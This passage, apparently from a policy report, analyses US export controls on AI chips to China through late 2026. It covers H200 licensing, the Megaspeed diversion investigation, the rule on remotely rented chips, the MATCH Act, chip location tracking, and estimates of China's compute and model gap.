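Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved Chinese companies to buy over 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to licensing records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Diffusion framework would have allowed most countries about 50,000 chips as powerful as the H200.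 Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

The records list these chips as approved but not shipped. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) points to scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing.

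Beijing began admitting H200s in August, starting with ByteDance and Tencent, but required an import licence in each case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips each company could buy under its American licences had to stay outside the mainland. This was hard to reconcile with the January rule, under which BIS would still by default refuse to license chips for Chinese companies' sites abroad. Hong Kong was one of the few places that could satisfy both governments, since US export law treats it as part of China.

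Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter it reported in November 2026. It then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). For much of the year, Chinese import policy restricted the H200 at least as much as American export policy did.

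### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, became the main test of whether the US could enforce its controls abroad. A Chinese gaming business had spun it off in 2023, and it went on to buy about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, the New York Times reported in October 2025. Megaspeed could legally rent out chips located in South-East Asia to Chinese customers, but moving the chips to China required a licence. US officials suspected that some of its chips had gone there.

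The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, according to a government timeline in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police, and the Justice Department took over the lead in a criminal investigation. The Justice Department has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing.

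In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and barred from China, were in a Shanghai data centre. The site had links to a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The report is strong evidence that someone diverted chips, but it does not prove that Megaspeed did. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

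Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors for 11 hours on 1 December. He said in a written statement that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that Megaspeed had not diverted any, "to the best of my knowledge". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Both accounts could be true, since other customers may have diverted chips.

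The committee's Republicans said Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Megaspeed had bought, what checks Nvidia had made, or why it had stopped selling. The chairman accused Huang of "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026). Two days later, Huang appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, raised reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

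Nvidia's knowledge matters because the controls largely depend on what the seller knows. BIS can settle the question in advance by putting a customer on the Entity List or by telling the seller, in an "is informed" letter, that sales to that customer need a licence. Nvidia says BIS had done neither when Nvidia voluntarily blocked Megaspeed. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner, and Meeks asked why the administration had not shared its concerns with Nvidia. Tim Scott told Commerce to preserve its records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025.

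A blacklisting in 2024 or early 2025 would have taken BIS little effort and removed Nvidia's main defence. It might also have warned the suspects during an investigation. That may be one reason for the delay, though the public timeline includes no explanation.

### November 2026: controls on rented chips

The controls had not covered chip rental because US export law applies to the movement of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a chip in Malaysia sends it data and gets results back, but the chip stays in Malaysia. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces the gap to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which put cloud computing outside the export regulations. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

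BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went on public display on 16 November and took effect three days later. According to BIS's press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. This is an odd thing for an agency to announce about its own rule, and it suggests that Commerce had lost control of the policy.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The rule adds together the capacity of digitally linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the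 limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A Chinese developer could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. That would be of little use for training a large model, which needs closely linked chips, but it could work for running many copies of a finished one.

Data-centre operators must now obtain a licence too if they start serving Chinese companies above the threshold after their chips have arrived. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged. BIS also has few ways to punish a Malaysian company that owns its chips outright. Its best threat is to cut off the next generation of chips, which works only while the company has no good alternative supplier.

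BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, because it considered them less of a security threat. The exemption may be hard to police, since the same chips can train language models.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS saw an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters or a parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed, so an American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia while a local competitor has to apply for licences. BIS also reduced the ways to overcome its presumption that any advanced processor is a restricted AI chip, which will make it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign foundries. It threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

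China called the controls "economic coercion". On 20 November Trump said the US was not allowing any data centres in other countries, because China would take them, and promised heavy penalties. His statement went well beyond the rule, and he admitted he had not briefed officials about it, EconoTimes reported.

### The MATCH Act and the Dutch objection

On 2 April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking tools. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other tool-supplying countries 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines, according to the Senate sponsors, as cited in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The threat of such action was unspoken when Washington negotiated with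 these allies in 2023, and the bill would write it into law with a deadline.

The bill's most far-reaching part concerns servicing. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of ASML's DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are thought to be running in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Huawei's Ascend chips depend on such machines. The machines need maintenance, software updates and spare parts, so the bill would let the United States use the lithography chokepoint even on those ASML has already sold.

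Critics quoted by IO+ reply that Chinese engineers could take the machines apart, copy them and maintain them without ASML. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that limits on sales would only make Chinese competitors build their own tools faster. Both objections are plausible, but a fab would probably lose output while its engineers learned to maintain the machines themselves.

The Dutch foreign ministry objected mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. It said each country should set its own export rules and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The Netherlands also has money at stake, since China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML could also face penalties in China, which this year adopted decrees against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign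 sanctions.

The bill had seemed unlikely to pass until the Megaspeed affair. Reiners (2026) reports in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that by 18 November it and two other bills on China's use of US chips looked set to be added to the annual defence bill. Reiners expected the White House to keep discretion over how strictly to apply the MATCH Act, so passing it would not guarantee a break with the Dutch.

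### Tracking chips and withdrawing models

Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would use the concentration of chip design to find out where chips are. It would bar the export of advanced AI chips that lack a way to verify their location, and would require sellers to report signs of diversion.

One proposed method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a coded challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. If a chip stopped replying, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

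Such checks might have exposed diverted chips earlier, but they do not identify who is renting a chip. They would also give Chinese regulators another reason to distrust American hardware, as the H20 dispute showed. They are attractive for AI governance because a few designers could add the feature to nearly all advanced chips, which would provide much of the information needed for the registry proposed by Sastry and colleagues.

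A US executive order in June 2026 set out a voluntary scheme for showing the government new models before release, and said that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now licenses models in practice.

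In its action against Anthropic, Commerce applied export controls to the models themselves, which it could do because the developer was American. This power did not depend on ASML, TSMC or Nvidia, and Commerce would have had it even if a hundred companies had made the chips.

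## What the controls had done to China's AI by late 2026

Chinese developers release models some months behind the best American ones, while Huawei produces less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia. The US controls could therefore seem to have failed if judged only by the models, or to have worked if judged only by the chips. A control can hurt China's chip factories without much reducing the compute its developers can use, and having less compute does not necessarily make their models much worse. The controls have also cost American and allied companies business.

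### What Chinese factories can make

SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips before the October 2022 controls. TechInsights had found one that July in a bitcoin-mining machine. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a much more complicated 7-nanometre SMIC processor. SMIC made it with immersion DUV machines it already owned, which the US rule on new tools did not cover. Chinese chipmakers also bought a lot of equipment while they could. China's spending on chipmaking equipment reached a record $49.6 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI, though much of it was for older kinds of chip.

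SMIC has advanced slowly since then. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei AI chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar processes (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer.

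Better lithography machines are still years away. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doubts that advanced Chinese lithography machines will arrive before 2030, so Khan's 2021 estimate of at least ten years still looks reasonable.

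Huawei got around SMIC's limits by using TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo in 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies in Huawei's stockpile, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. A die is a single piece of silicon. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two, so the stockpile could supply up to 1.45 million of these chips. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory, so its sales are a poor measure of what China can make alone.

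High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has replaced SMIC's manufacturing capacity as the main bottleneck in China's AI chip production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC will have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, of which Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. Chinese firms stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, before the US controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce HBM in quantity.

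The shortage has changed Huawei's designs. Its new Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. One apparently uses slower, more available memory and is meant for reading a user's prompt, which depends mostly on processing speed. The other uses scarce HBM and is better at writing the answer, which depends more on memory speed.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, based on the memory it can get:

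- 750,000 chips with the slower memory;
- 430,000 with HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025;
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM.

The smuggling figures are the weakest part, because Epoch AI inferred them from revenue jumps at two Samsung memory distributors. The total matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. An earlier Bloomberg report, carried in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, put Huawei's 2026 target at up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only about 800,000 two-die chips. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

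### How much compute China has

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing a chip's 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100. The measure ignores memory and software, so it probably overstates the performance of chips from Huawei, whose software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every source of supply to early 2026 and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world total. Chips rented abroad were the largest and least certain source, at about 1.03 million, followed by Chinese-designed chips at about 904,000, legal imports at 460,000 and smuggled chips at 452,000. In the same work, Corvino separately estimated how much compute China's AI models need for training and use, and reached nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging,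 but two estimates with such wide ranges could easily agree by chance.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It blends two estimates. One starts from the chips that indictments and press investigations report leaving the legal supply chain, and scales that number up for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes public. Epoch AI's central guess for that share is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. ChinaTalk's lower figure is only a partial check on Epoch AI's, since both draw on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

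Customs records provide separate evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. But some of their data is private, and the customs category they use includes ordinary servers.

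Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. It assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI chip output, which leaves about 220,000 for other designers. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s have legally entered mainland China since December 2025.

Smuggling in 2026 is harder to estimate. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade that year. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion in the largest US smuggling case, against employees of the server maker Supermicro, corresponds to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same rate, $11 billion would buy about 350,000 chips.

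| Supply in 2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| Other Chinese designers | – | – | 220,000 |
| Legal H200 imports | 40,000 | 1.0 | 40,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 350,000 | 1.76 | 620,000 |
| **China, total** | | | **1,760,000** |
| **Nvidia, worldwide** | 5,900,000 | 3.9 | **23,000,000** |

Nvidia's output is thus about 13 times China's new supply. If smuggling in 2026 fell within Epoch AI's 90% range for 2025, the ratio would be between about 9 and 17. Nvidia's output is an imperfect measure of US supply because the company sells to many countries, but it also leaves out the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. The calculation also excludes rented chips, and counting them would narrow the gap. About two-fifths of Huawei's share depends on foreign memory that China stockpiled or smuggled.

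Large training runs need many chips close together, so the size of single sites matters as well. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the power available to its computers from the number and size of the cooling units, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips would be inside. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but none that they found comes close to Colossus 2.

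### Why the models are closer than the chips

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one index, and every model at the top of it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, with a range of four to 14, even though their developers have much less compute. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. If AI progress speeds up, a constant gap in months would mean a growing difference in ability.

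Efficient training is one explanation. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using chip time worth about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and research. The 2022 rule had allowed exports of the H800 to China, so DeepSeek benefited from that gap as well as from good engineering. It also published its methods, which American companies can use on far more chips.

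Rented compute gives Chinese developers access to newer chips than they can legally import. ChinaTalk doubted that they could use it for large training runs, because sending data abroad adds delay. That objection seems weak, since the heaviest traffic in training is between chips in the same data centre. China's limits on exporting user data may be a bigger obstacle. Researchers have found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), but those traces may not show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented in a country such as Malaysia.

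In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This reduces the need for chips because the developer can skip some of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this. An unnamed US official called distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The documents show that developers use distillation, but not how much worse their models would be without it.

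The same model can benefit from all three, so nobody has been able to work out how much each contributed. Their relative contributions matter for policy because chip controls can reduce access to rented compute but do little about distillation.

Chinese chips have so far helped more with running models than with training them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that DeepSeek later released the weights of V4-Pro, which developers can run on several Ascend systems. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for another model, V4.1 Flash.

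Training on Chinese chips may be becoming practical too. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Even if the claim is true, Chinese chips could still be slower or more expensive. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, mainly because Chinese chips' software is unstable and poorly documented.

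### What the controls cost suppliers

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues at the New York Fed and elsewhere. The paper compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers were put on US government restricted lists with other American firms, before and after the listings. It is a quasi-experiment because the government's sudden decisions, rather than the researchers, determined which firms were affected.

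The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the government had not listed. They also formed fewer new relationships in China, apparently because they feared a customer would pass goods on to a listed firm. Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that suppliers made up for this with new business at home or in friendly countries. The affected firms lost $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank loans fell.

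The $130 billion is a fall in share prices, so it reflects investors' expectations, not sales the firms had already lost. A later paper, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, found that the share prices then recovered. Investors may have oversold the shares, or they may have wanted a higher return for holding risky ones. The original study also measures the effect of blacklisting particular customers, which may differ from the effect of banning chips above a certain performance level.

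Nvidia's losses in China have been large. Huang said its market share there had "dropped to zero", while Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But Beijing also blocked Nvidia's chips. And because a memory shortage limits how many chips Nvidia can make, it can probably sell elsewhere many of those it would have sold in China. ASML gained at first as Chinese buyers rushed to get its machines, but it may lose sales later if Chinese toolmakers replace it.

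### Did the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Huang and others argue that tighter controls only push China towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. One plausible mechanism is that Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips use Huawei's, find the faults in its software and help fix them. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst quoted by Tao, said a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. Alibaba introduced a high-end AI chip of its own while Washington was holding up H200 licences, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*.

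The controls have also steered Chinese investment towards tools that remain available. Huawei plans to make up for SMIC's older process by stacking layers of processor silicon, and most of the bonding equipment it needs is not under export controls. Epoch AI notes that China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such equipment, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year. The first Ascend chip with stacked layers is not due until 2030.

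Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that China will build up the industry whatever the US does. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 support this view and weaken Huang's case for selling more, since a government content to depend on Nvidia would have let its companies buy freely.

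Defenders of the controls add that chipmaking tools and memory still hold China back, and that chip exports would relieve the shortage. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which fits Epoch AI's estimates. The article also claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. That looks far too strong, since Epoch AI already puts Huawei at nearly 4% of Nvidia.

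Heim, who had moved to the research organisation RAND, argued that good Chinese models do not prove the controls failed. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview that followed DeepSeek's early successes, he pointed out that DeepSeek still had powerful chips from before the rules tightened. A developer can also have enough chips to train one good model but too few for everything else. It then runs fewer experiments, has fewer AI agents to help with its research, and serves fewer users, which leaves it less money to buy more chips. Heim expected the gap in models to widen again if training came to need millions of chips.

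The prediction about users has not clearly come true. Tao cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026. That figure includes people who tried it once, and a chatbot needs far less compute than an agent working for hours, so a shortage could still limit the more valuable uses. Heim's argument is also hard to refute, because the damage it predicts could appear later.

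The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how China's AI would have developed without them. Huawei has grown since 2022, but the controls may not have caused this, because demand for AI chips rose everywhere and China was already subsidising its industry. The compute gap is also an uncertain measure of how well the controls worked, because some of it may come from weaker investment. In the same interview as Heim, the historian Chris Miller noted that renting GPUs was reportedly cheaper in China than in the US, and that most big Chinese technology companies had not increased their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as American ones. The evidence on memory is better. Chinese firms stockpiled HBM just before a deadline and Huawei then designed a chip to do without it, which is hard to explain without the controls.

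A steady seven-month gap between models could mean that the controls did nothing, or that they stopped China from catching up. The next year may provide a better test. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and rented chips, together with an end to H200 exports, would raise the American compute advantage in 2027 from six times to twelve. If Chinese models stayed about seven months behind despite that, compute could hardly be their main constraint. If they fell further behind, it would still be hard to tell how much was due to chips, because American companies are also trying to stop distillation.
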